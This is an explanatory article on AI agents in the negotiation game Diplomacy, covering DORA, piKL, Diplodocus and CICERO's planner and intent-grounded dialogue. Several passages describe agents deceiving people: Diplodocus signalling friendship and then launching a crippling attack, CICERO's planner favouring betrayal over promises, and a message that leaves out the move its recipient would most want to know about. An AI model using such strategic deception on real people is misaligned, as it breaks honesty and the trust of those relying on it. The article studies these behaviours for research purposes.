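# Language models in Diplomacy and other games of negotiation and deceit, from CICERO to 2026

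## How Diplomacy is played and why talk makes it hard for machines

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer, an American, worked out the game in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. It uses no dice, and the only luck is in the draw for who plays which country. The players talk in private before every move, and they are free to lie.

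AI researchers have used Diplomacy as a test for decades because a program that plays it has to cooperate with the same rivals it is trying to beat. For most of that time, the programs could not talk as people do. Language models, neural networks that learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, changed that. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that CICERO, a Meta program that combines a language model with a planner, had ranked in the top 10% of an online league of human players. General language models have since played Diplomacy too, along with hidden-role games such as Werewolf and games of plain bargaining.

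### The board and the orders

The players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. Each center supports one unit, either an army or a fleet, so the number of centers a player holds sets the size of their forces. Every country starts with three centers except Russia, which has four. The other twelve start out neutral, and players usually capture them in the first few moves. After that, players can grow only by taking centers from each other.

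A player who holds 18 centers wins outright. More often nobody reaches 18, and the survivors agree on a draw or the game stops at a fixed date. Researchers then commonly use sum-of-squares scoring, which gives a player with C centers a score of C² divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's centers. If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4, they score about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The formula rewards being ahead, since the leader gets 44% of the points with 35% of the centers.

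Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows half an hour of negotiation before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. Then every player secretly writes one order per unit, and all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across water. Centers change hands only after the Fall turn, when players add or remove units to match the number of centers they own.

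Only one unit may occupy a region, and every unit has a strength of one. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than whatever opposes it, and a tie leaves every unit in place. Players can break ties with support orders. A supporting unit stays in place and adds its strength to another unit's move or defense, even if that unit belongs to a different player.

### One attack, played three ways

In a diagram of CICERO's design, Bakhtin and colleagues show Italy asking Austria to support its move into Bulgaria. To see how such a request works in the game, suppose that a Turkish army is in Bulgaria, which is a supply center. An Italian army is next door in Greece, and an Austrian army is in Serbia, which borders both Bulgaria and Greece.

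Italy first attacks Bulgaria alone. It orders its army in Greece to move there, and Turkey orders its army in Bulgaria to hold. The two armies have equal strength, so the attack fails and both stay where they are.

Now Italy talks to Austria first, and Austria orders its army in Serbia to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria. With two units against one, the Italian army enters Bulgaria, and the Turkish army must retreat to a free neighboring region or leave the board. If this happens in the Fall, Italy gains a center and Turkey loses one. The support counts only because Austria named the exact move Italy ordered, so it would have had no effect if the two players had misunderstood each other about which unit was going where.

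In the third version, Austria makes the same promise in the same words but orders its army to hold. The attack is again one against one and fails, just as it would have without the conversation.

Austria could hurt Italy more by attacking Greece than by ignoring Italy's request for help in taking a center. Its army in Serbia can move into Greece with support from a second Austrian army in Albania. The Italian army, having failed to leave Greece, defends with a strength of one against two and has to retreat. Greece borders only three land regions, and all are closed to it. Turkey occupies Bulgaria, Austria occupies Albania, and the rules forbid a retreat to Serbia, where the attack came from. The Italian army is therefore removed from the board.

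Honest support can also fail. If another Turkish army attacks Serbia from Rumania on the same turn, it cuts the Austrian support, even if the attack itself fails. Italy can tell afterwards whether Austria broke its promise or had its support cut, because all players see each other's orders.

### Why anyone makes a promise

No rule makes players keep their agreements, even written ones. Wizards of the Coast explains an ordinary point about movement with an example in which Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but keeps it there, leaving two German units stuck behind it.

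Players make agreements anyway because they have little choice. A country with three units cannot push back a neighbor with three units if both play sensibly. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) notes that ties often leave players unable to make effective progress on their own. Two countries working together can push back a third, so most of the early talk is about which two will ally.

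Calhamer (1975) argued in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that a player is better off with breakable alliances than with none, since the partner may keep them. A player without allies also looks suspicious, and the neighbors become readier to combine against that player. Calhamer's favorite pacts need very little trust because the position on the board enforces them. For example, Germany and Russia might both agree to stay out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea, none of which is a supply center. Whoever breaks the deal captures nothing on the first move, and the victim has a turn to respond.

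Reputation also gives players a reason to keep their word. Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* warns new players that a consistent liar will eventually run out of willing allies. Calhamer advised betraying an ally, which players call a stab, only when the blow is heavy enough to prevent retaliation, and never for the sake of one unit. But only one player can win outright, so alliances will fall apart, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out, and the partner planning the break has good reason to sound friendly until then.

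### With and without talk

Players call messages "press". Full-press Diplomacy allows free private negotiation. No-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, allows no messages, but players can still signal through their orders. They can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit unasked, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measured how talk affects the support that people give to other countries' units. Such orders made up about the same share of all support orders in games with private messages (14.4%) as in games without messages (14.7%). The paper counted one as effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. But 23.6% were effective in games with private messages, compared with 12.1% in games with only public messages and 7.7% in games without messages.

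This threefold difference probably overstates the effect somewhat. People chose which kind of game to join, so the players may have differed, and some "ineffective" supports in silent games were presumably successful signals. Even so, the pattern fits the Bulgarian example, in that players can easily offer help without talking but have trouble directing it where it is useful.

### What a program has to learn

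Even without talk, a Diplomacy player can have roughly 10²⁴ possible combinations of orders in a single turn, because one player can have as many as 17 units and a typical unit has about 26 legal orders. Most combinations are useless, and the good ones can be very hard to find. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a strong French position that exactly two of Austria's possible sets of orders can break. Random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries.

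Programs deal with this difficulty by learning a policy and a value function. The policy gives a probability for each action a player might take in a given position, and the value function estimates the score the player can expect from that position. A program can learn a policy by imitation learning, which trains it to predict what people did in recorded games. It can also learn by self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely.

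Early Diplomacy bots learned little or nothing in this way. Programmers wrote their rules by hand, and the bots that negotiated did so in a formal language. The best known is the language of DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment of 2002. It has 14 levels, numbered in tens, and a bot at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and specific orders, but cannot say anything outside the fixed vocabulary. Albert, the strongest of these bots, estimated each order's chance of success and built up trust between powers even when playing without messages. Paquette and colleagues began the move to neural networks by collecting 156,468 human games and training a network called DipNet to imitate the moves. DipNet played only no-press games, which have no messages. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9% of games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8%.

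### Why self-play is not enough

After imitation, the obvious next step was self-play, which had worked well in chess, Go and poker. Those successes were mostly in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Calhamer describes a standoff that shows what sets these games apart. Italy owns Naples and Tunis, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet that can reach either. If both fleets sail to the same place, they block each other and Italy keeps both centers, but if they sail to different places, Turkey takes one.

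Suppose Italy goes to Naples with probability p. Turkey then succeeds with probability 1 − p if it chooses Naples and with probability p if it chooses Tunis. A clever Turkey picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so Italy does best with p = ½, and Turkey then succeeds half the time whatever it does. Italy can guarantee this without knowing whether the Turkish player is a genius, a beginner or a machine.

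The two players are then at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy has this kind of guarantee. Given enough computing power, certain self-play methods will find one without any human examples. In a balanced game, the result is a player that nobody can beat on average.

The guarantee disappears once players share some interests. When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but a driver who follows the home rule in a country with the opposite rule will crash. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) reproduced this with ten simulated agents in a small traffic game. Some training runs settled on the left and others on the right. Agents scored well with partners from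 their own run and worse with agents from a run that had chosen the other side. Self-play alone could not determine which side another group used, but adding a small sample of that group's behavior to the training made agents much more likely to learn it.

Diplomacy has the same problem. Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent called DORA that learned no-press Diplomacy without human data. At each position, a policy network proposes a short list of actions for every player. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for that single turn, using a value network to judge the outcomes, and trains both networks on the result. To find moves missing from the lists, it alters the orders of a few neighboring units and keeps changes that do better. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria.

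In seven-player games, DORA's results depended on which agents it played with. When six copies of DORA played with one agent built on human data, that agent did extremely poorly. When one DORA played with six agents built on human data, DORA underperformed. Overall strength or weakness does not readily explain both results. The most likely explanation is that the game has several equilibria, and that DORA had learned one that human-style players do not use. The opponents in this test were programs imitating people, but in the CICERO paper Bakhtin and colleagues report that self-play also did poorly in games with several human players. Earlier results from DipNet hinted at the same problem. After self-play, the share of its support orders for other powers' units that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%, though its overall rating hardly changed.

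*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) addressed this problem by keeping the planning and penalizing it for departing from human play, an approach called piKL.

Language makes all this harder because the meanings of words are conventions. Two copies of a program could swap the meanings of "attack" and "support" and score exactly as before, so self-play doesn't favor English. Earlier experiments had produced agents that succeeded at their task in a language nobody could read. A full-press Diplomacy program therefore has to learn its language from people. Chess and poker programs never faced this problem, since talk is useless between pure adversaries.

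Players seldom write messages that translate directly into orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from human games into a formal notation. About half, 4,412, stated no intention about moves, and only 598 contained everything needed to identify one. The rest left something out. In one example, England tells Germany that it can take St. Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and adds, "I will support you there." The message names no units, so the annotators had to use the board position to work out that a German fleet in the Skagerrak would move into Sweden and that England's fleet in Norway would provide the support.

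## Planning moves that people will accept: Diplodocus and CICERO's planner

DORA, the agent that learned Diplomacy without human data, beat top human players at the two-player game between France and Austria. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side to play. Bakhtin and colleagues put its overall score at 78% after correcting for luck.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where an average player scores one seventh, or about 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. Yet one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA from a different random start. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six copies from the other, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed. The two runs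 had probably learned different ways to cooperate, and more training of the same kind would not have led either toward the way people cooperate.

### Copying people and then planning

The opposite approach, copying people, tends to produce weak players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave the example of Maia, a chess program that imitates people of a chosen rating. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games. It probably does better in those because people have little time to calculate and rely on intuition, which a network can copy.

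Jacob and colleagues added a search that looks ahead but favors the moves the network predicts a human would make. In chess, this raised the share of 1900-rated players' moves that the program predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. For professional Go players, the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but with some settings the search also beat the network alone in more than 90% of games. The search presumably improved the predictions because people plan ahead too. Improving both prediction and play is useful in Diplomacy, where a planner has to predict six other players as well as choose its own moves.

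For Diplomacy they developed piKL, which assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximize

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term, u(π), is the player's expected score given what everyone else is likely to do. The anchor policy τ is a policy copied from human games. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)), summed over all actions a

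It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on actions that people rarely take. The anchor strength, λ, sets the player's penalty for each unit of departure.

The policy that maximizes U has a simple form. The probability of each action is proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from action a. In other words, piKL starts from the human probability of an action, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. An action with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero, however good it looks.

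### A promise at three values of λ

Suppose Austria has promised to support Italy's move into Bulgaria. The anchor gives a probability of 0.8 that a person in Austria's place keeps the promise and 0.2 that they betray Italy. Keeping the promise has a value of 0.40 and betrayal has a value of 0.50, on a scale where an outright win is 1.

The anchor's odds of betrayal are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The extra 0.10 in value multiplies these odds by exp(0.10/λ).

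| λ | Multiplier | Odds of betrayal | Probability of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 5,507 | nearly 100% |

The planner hardly moves from human habits at λ = 1 and ignores them at λ = 0.01. The middle case, λ = 0.1, shows why piKL mixes the two actions. Always betraying would score 0.50 minus a penalty of 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, leaving 0.34. Copying the anchor exactly would score 0.42 with no penalty. Betraying 40% of the time scores about 0.44 minus a penalty of about 0.01, for a slightly higher total of 0.43.

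The example holds the values fixed, but in a real game they depend on the other players, who are also choosing. piKL therefore works in rounds. In each round it computes a new policy for every player against the others' current policies, and then folds the result into a running average:

average after round t = (t − 1)/t × previous average + 1/t × new policy

Suppose that betrayal is worth 0.50 to Austria if Italy trusts it but only 0.30 if Italy leaves a unit behind on guard, while keeping the promise is worth 0.40 in both cases. If Italy's average policy is to guard half the time, betrayal is also worth 0.40. Austria then gains nothing by betraying Italy, so its probability of betrayal returns to the anchor's 20% whatever the value of λ. Jacob and colleagues proved that their version of the procedure converges to an equilibrium in which each player's policy is optimal when the penalty is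 included. In no-press Diplomacy, the procedure predicted people's moves as accurately as imitation did and played much better.

### Allowing for different kinds of players

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally ready to depart from habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* replaced it with a probability distribution over values of λ, in a method called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). Each value represents a type of player, and in every round the algorithm draws a type for each player and computes that type's policy. If Austria is equally likely to have any of the three values in the table, Italy should expect betrayal about 54% of the time.

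The method also lets the agent play differently from how it predicts others will play. Diplodocus, the no-press agent that the team at Meta built with DiL-piKL, plans as if each player is equally likely to have any of four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. It includes itself in this assumption because the other players do not know which value it uses. It then plays the policy for λ = 0.0001, so it chooses its own moves almost entirely for score while expecting others to play largely as humans do. On the first turn it uses higher values, which give it a more human range of openings.

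Diplodocus trained by self-play much as DORA did, except that DiL-piKL computed the equilibrium on each turn, using a human anchor that stayed fixed throughout training. One version, Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the other, Diplodocus-High, with 0.01 and 0.1.

The team also built a simpler agent, BRBot, which assumes that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation policy and finds the best reply to it. Because an imitation policy blunders more than people do, BRBot can learn to rely on mistakes that its opponents will not make. Against a mixed population of other programs, BRBot scored an average of 18%, compared with 29% for Diplodocus-Low and 28% for Diplodocus-High, each with a standard error of one point.

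### Diplodocus against people

The team then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of four agents played 50 games, each time against six people. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. From 1909 on, the game could end at random each game year, so nobody could plan around a known last turn. The organizers paid people by the hour to remove a motive for colluding.

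The rankings below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The ratings here are adjusted for the strength of the opponents and the country each player drew.

| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
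| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ± figures are one standard error. The order at the top means little, because Diplodocus-High and the best-ranked person are two points apart and the standard error of that difference is about seven points. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is also too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence that Diplodocus is stronger comes from the much larger number of games between programs. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three times its standard error. That comparison matters most here because both agents learned by self-play and differed mainly in the human anchor. The tournament was flawed in one respect, as the contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

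Three expert players reviewed games from each agent without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Their complaints about DORA were more consistent. It picked fights it could not win alone, and one expert noted that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. BRBot, by contrast, offered support in all directions, even when this would have helped other players take its own centers.

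Even with an anchor in human play, Diplodocus could play unconventionally and betray other players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO. In one game Zijlstra was Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centers. It then built two fleets and gave his units support they did not need, which he read as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. In another game it abandoned all of England, took safer ground elsewhere and later recaptured its homeland. The betrayal in the first game fits the agent's design, since the anchor captures which signals people respond to, but at λ = 0.0001 almost nothing in the formula stops the agent from attacking a player after signaling friendship.

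Other researchers have reused the method. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied a distribution over λ to partners of varying skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and *DipLLM* (2025) used piKL in a Diplomacy agent built on a language model. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) added a KL penalty to self-play for simulated driving, but swapped the two policies in the penalty. Its penalty therefore mainly discourages the agent from neglecting actions that people take, while piKL mainly penalizes actions that people don't take.

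### How messages enter CICERO's plans

Diplodocus could ignore conversation because its games had none. CICERO uses a different anchor, a language model that reads the board, the recent orders and the messages one player has sent and received, and then predicts the orders of all seven players. If Austria writes that it will support Italy into Bulgaria, the predicted probability of that order goes up, and planning starts from the updated predictions.

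False messages can easily skew this model's predictions when it is used on its own. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which it gave a probability of about 94% that England would convoy an army to Norway. They then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave 85% to the convoy to Belgium. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned that thanks and compliance go together, but it could not distinguish this correlation from causation.

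piKL corrects this by weighing the anchor against the value of each action. CICERO narrows each player's options to 35 candidate sets of orders, some suggested by the language model and some by a faster policy that sees no messages. It then has to predict what six people will do, although it can read only its own conversations with them.

Planning for all seven players at once would treat them as if they all had the same information. If CICERO, playing Italy, told Austria in private that it would move to Venice, France could react in the plan to a message it never saw. CICERO therefore pairs itself with each other player separately, computes an anchor from their shared conversation, and runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between the two. The faster policy fills in the other five players' orders. This produces six predictions, one for each opponent.

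Separate predictions miss the deals that other players make with each other. Suppose France is equally likely to attack Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support an attack on either. Treated as independent, the two predictions mismatch half the time. But if France and Germany have talked, their orders probably match. CICERO deals with this by sampling 1,000 combinations of everyone else's orders and giving each one a weight:

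weight = probability when the players' orders are linked / probability when they are independent

Both probabilities come from a policy that learned, without reading messages, which orders tend to go together. If each matching combination has a probability of 45% under the linked policy and 25% under the independent one, its weight is 45/25, or 1.8. Each mismatched combination has probabilities of 5% and 25%, so its weight is 0.2. After weighting, France and Germany coordinate 90% of the time.

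CICERO finally picks its own orders. It takes the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where u(a) is the expected score against the weighted combinations and τ includes the conversation. This λ is much smaller than most of those CICERO uses to predict other people, which run from 0.001 to 0.3 before some scaling. The conversation therefore shapes what CICERO expects from others more than it shapes what CICERO does.

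Suppose CICERO is the Austria of the earlier example. Keeping the promise gets 0.40 + 0.003 × log 0.8, or about 0.399. Betrayal gets 0.50 + 0.003 × log 0.2, or about 0.495, and wins easily. Betrayal would win even if it were worth just 0.0042 more than keeping the promise, less than half a percentage point of score. So what CICERO has said works as a tie-breaker between moves of nearly equal value. The same small λ protects it from the false thank-you message. Even if the anchor gave 85% to Belgium and only 10% to Norway, Norway would need an advantage of just 0.0064 to score higher.

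CICERO's planner does not account for the damage that a broken promise does to a relationship. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how dialogue affects relations over a whole game. The value function takes the board and recent orders as input but no messages, so it can account for Austria's attack on Italy but not for Austria's earlier promise not to attack.

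### Learning what a position is worth

This plan depends entirely on the value function. Human games alone are poor training data for it, because they supplied only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence of how good any one mid-game position was. Self-play can supply far more games, but simulating their conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of compute.

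The team found a way to keep the effects of conversation without the conversations. A policy trained to predict the orders of all seven players together learns that France and Germany often act in concert, even though it never sees them negotiate. Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL, uses this joint policy as one anchor for everyone. The probability of a full set of orders a, covering all the players, is proportional to

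τ(a) · exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ), summed over all players i

With a separate anchor for each player, self-play would match an attack with its support only by chance. The shared anchor keeps the two moves correlated, while the exponential term favors combinations that are good for the players involved.

With 35 candidates for each of seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations, too many for the full calculation. CICERO's training therefore used a shortcut called Correlated Best Response. At each position, it estimated the improved policy from 100 samples, with λ = 0.03, and moved the network one small step toward that policy, while the human anchor stayed fixed throughout.

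Brown and colleagues tested the resulting value function against one trained with DiL-piKL, which assumes that players choose independently. In games against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent scored 55% with CICERO's value function and 47% with the other. Against agents that did choose independently, it scored 22% with CICERO's and 26% with the other. This is good evidence that the training taught the network about coordination in particular, since a generally better value function should have won both tests. In a separate test of the whole system against six imitation agents that sent messages, CICERO scored 32.0%, and 25.8% when it used a value function learned only from human games.

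### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a position in which CICERO, playing France, is fighting England, and both would gain by stopping. CICERO has proposed a truce so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy. The team tried three different replies from England on the same board.

In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts shifting its armies away from the coast.

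In the second, England refuses, saying that CICERO has been fighting it all game and that it can't trust France. CICERO now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.

In the third, England again agrees, but only if CICERO moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects this condition because leaving both would expose CICERO too much. CICERO still withdraws its fleet, though England did not ask for that this time, but keeps its armies where they can defend the coast.

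CICERO changes its plans in response to an offer when people who write such things usually follow through, and when following through would not hurt the sender much. It does not classify any of these messages as honest or deceptive. Whether it does what the sender asks depends mostly on how much the move would help CICERO, which is why England gets neither of the army moves it asks for in the third reply.

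The team chose these replies to show the mechanism at work, so they aren't evidence of how often it works. The orders in CICERO's games with people are better evidence. Brown and colleagues counted the supported moves that involved CICERO and another player and that the supported unit actually made. CICERO's final orders produced 2.6 of these per game. The orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages, would have produced 2.1, and Diplodocus-High's would have produced 1.6. The people in those games averaged 3.5, so talking during the turn closed a little over a third of the gap between CICERO's initial plans and the human average.

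## How CICERO wrote messages that matched its planned moves

CICERO's planner chooses orders, but the other players expect conversation. In a diagram by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays Austria and asks Italy to support its move from Vienna to Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. CICERO answers, "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL." SER, GRE and BUL are Serbia, Greece and Bulgaria.

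A language model trained only to write like Diplomacy players could produce this reply even when the army in Serbia had different orders. CICERO usually avoids this by choosing its orders first and then writing a message that matches them.

*CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement of the program, describes how it writes a message. After piKL predicts everyone's moves, CICERO picks the moves the message should be about. A dialogue model then writes several candidate messages, and filters remove the bad ones.

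### A model that writes like a player

The dialogue model began as R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). R2C2 had learned from internet text by repairing damaged passages. The team trained it further on games from webDiplomacy, a website that supplied 125,261 games after removing personal details. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages.

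The model had to predict each message from what the sender knew at that moment. Its input included the sender's conversations with all six other players, the recent orders, the current board and the time since the last message. It also included a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5. During games, CICERO always set this rating to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

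Imitation produced messages of uneven style, especially at the start of a game, when there was no conversation to continue. To fix this, the team inserted two messages written by expert players into the message history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other countries. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, people preferred the version with the inserted examples 73% of the time.

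This made the messages read better but did not connect them to the planner. An imitation model writes what a good player in that position would probably write, and that player may have had a different plan from CICERO's.

### What an intent is

To connect CICERO's messages to its planned moves, the team gave the dialogue model another input, called the intent. They define a message's intent as the actions that the sender and the recipient are most likely to take if neither writes anything more after the message arrives. It covers the current turn and several later ones.

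For the reply to Italy, the intent would include Italy's order to move from Greece to Bulgaria and Austria's order for Serbia to support that move. It would also include the move from Vienna to Bohemia and Italy's support for it. The condition that nobody writes anything more ties the intent to the state of the conversation when the message was sent, regardless of what the players agreed later.

The team considered richer kinds of intent, such as the tone of a message, the moves of a third player, or a few selected moves to focus on. They decided against these because such intents would have been harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model combinations unlike anything in its training.

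Intents also greatly reduce how much the language model must learn about the rules. The planner considers only legal orders, so a model that follows its intent is unlikely to propose an impossible move.

### Labeling the human messages

The players on webDiplomacy left no record of their intents, so the team had to infer one for each message. There are two reasons not to use the obvious label, the orders that the two players actually gave at the end of the turn.

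One problem with labeling each message with the move its sender went on to make is that players lie. Suppose a human Austria promised to support Italy into Bulgaria and then attacked Greece. The promise would carry the label "attack Greece". After enough such examples, the model would learn that people planning an attack often write promises of support, and it would do the same whenever the planner chose an attack. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on CICERO, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data".

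The other reason is that plans change during a turn. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France says no, because its army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. England's question doesn't match the final orders, because it offered to help the French army stay in Belgium.

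The team therefore trained a separate intent model to predict orders from the board and the conversation, and used its predictions as labels.

The CICERO team first removed the turns that seemed most likely to contain lies. There were 12.9 million messages, too many to read, so the team used a dialogue model to roughly identify these turns. For each turn, the model estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given what the players had said and done. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which they called the "truthful" subset.

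When labeling a message, the researchers cut off the conversation right after it. The intent model therefore had no information about Holland when it labeled England's question about Belgium.

Cutting off the conversation leaves many offers unanswered, and people often refuse offers. The team therefore followed the real message with an invented one from each player, "I've entered those orders," so that the intent model would predict what the two would do if they had agreed. To predict the recipient's orders, the team also left out conversations with other players, which made the recipient appear to be coordinating only with the sender.

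Bakhtin and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages that they had matched to orders by hand. They counted a prediction as correct if it contained the orders the message described.

| Labeling method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Basic model that predicts orders | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Also inserting the agreement | 93% |
| Also training only on the "truthful" subset | 97% |

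The largest gain came from the better starting point. Removing the suspected lies added four points, or about eight messages in this small test. The test is also lenient, since a prediction could pass with every order wrong except the one the message was about. But it shows that the labels rarely got that order wrong, and getting it right mattered most for the dialogue model.

The team then trained the dialogue model on the human messages with these labels. A promise of support was now usually labeled with an order to give support, even if its writer had gone on to attack. The labels helped the model predict messages, so it learned to write about the orders it was given. During a game, the planner supplied those orders.

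More recent designs still separate the decision from the wording, but they can get this kind of control by instructing a language model instead of labeling millions of messages. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as negotiators, includes a simulated buyer or seller that sets its action and price before it writes anything. A language model then receives the action and price, with instructions to write a message that matches them exactly and to leave the action unchanged.

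### Choosing what to talk about

CICERO's half of the intent for the current turn is the set of orders it plans to give. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this maximizes honesty and makes coordination easier. CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. Goff, writing from the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message.

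This choice may lead CICERO to tell a player which of their centers it is about to attack. It also leaves the dialogue model with few good examples to follow when CICERO plans an attack, because people rarely warn their victims.

The recipient's half of the intent contains the moves CICERO is trying to get the other player to make. If CICERO is playing France and this half has England supporting France's move into Burgundy, the model might write "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" (an example from Meta).

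CICERO first rules out orders that the recipient is unlikely to make. An option remains only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option, according to both the planner and a second model that predicts the intents behind the messages people send in similar situations. CICERO then picks the remaining option that is worth the most to itself. Without this filter, it would constantly ask for unrealistic favors.

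The invented numbers below show how this would work when CICERO plays Austria. For simplicity, they cover only Italy's army in Tyrolia.

| Italian order | Probability from planner | Probability from model of human messages | Value to CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Vienna to Bohemia | 40% | 35% | 0.21 |
| Hold | 35% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Move to Munich | 22% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Move to Trieste | 3% | 4% | 0.12 |

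The cutoffs are 4% in the planner's column and 6% in the other. An Italian attack on Munich would be worth the most to CICERO, but people hardly ever suggest it in this invented position, so CICERO rules it out. The attack on Trieste, an Austrian center, misses both cutoffs. Support and holding remain, and CICERO asks for support because it is worth more. If no option meets both cutoffs, CICERO uses the most likely intent from the model of human messages.

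That same model fills in both players' moves for later turns. Running the planner for those turns would mostly be wasted effort, because nobody knows what the board will look like by then.

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of intents by giving the dialogue model three plans for England in the same position. In one, England convoys an army to Belgium with help from France and Germany, and the model asks both for support. In another, the army goes to Norway and England also moves into the Barents Sea against Russia. The model tells Germany about both moves, but only asks Russia whether it would mind an English army in Norway. Both messages fit the plan, though the one to Russia omits the Barents Sea move, which Russia would most want to know about.

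The record of CICERO's intents has also helped other researchers. Wongkamjan and colleagues could take CICERO's planned moves from its logs, but had to ask human players for theirs before each negotiation.

### Deciding when to write, and keeping up

Another model, trained on the timing of human messages, decided whether CICERO should write to a given player. It did not take the intent as input, so it could miss a moment when the plan depended on talking to someone. The team therefore added a rule that CICERO would try to send a player a message whenever its initial plan had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two game years, the rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

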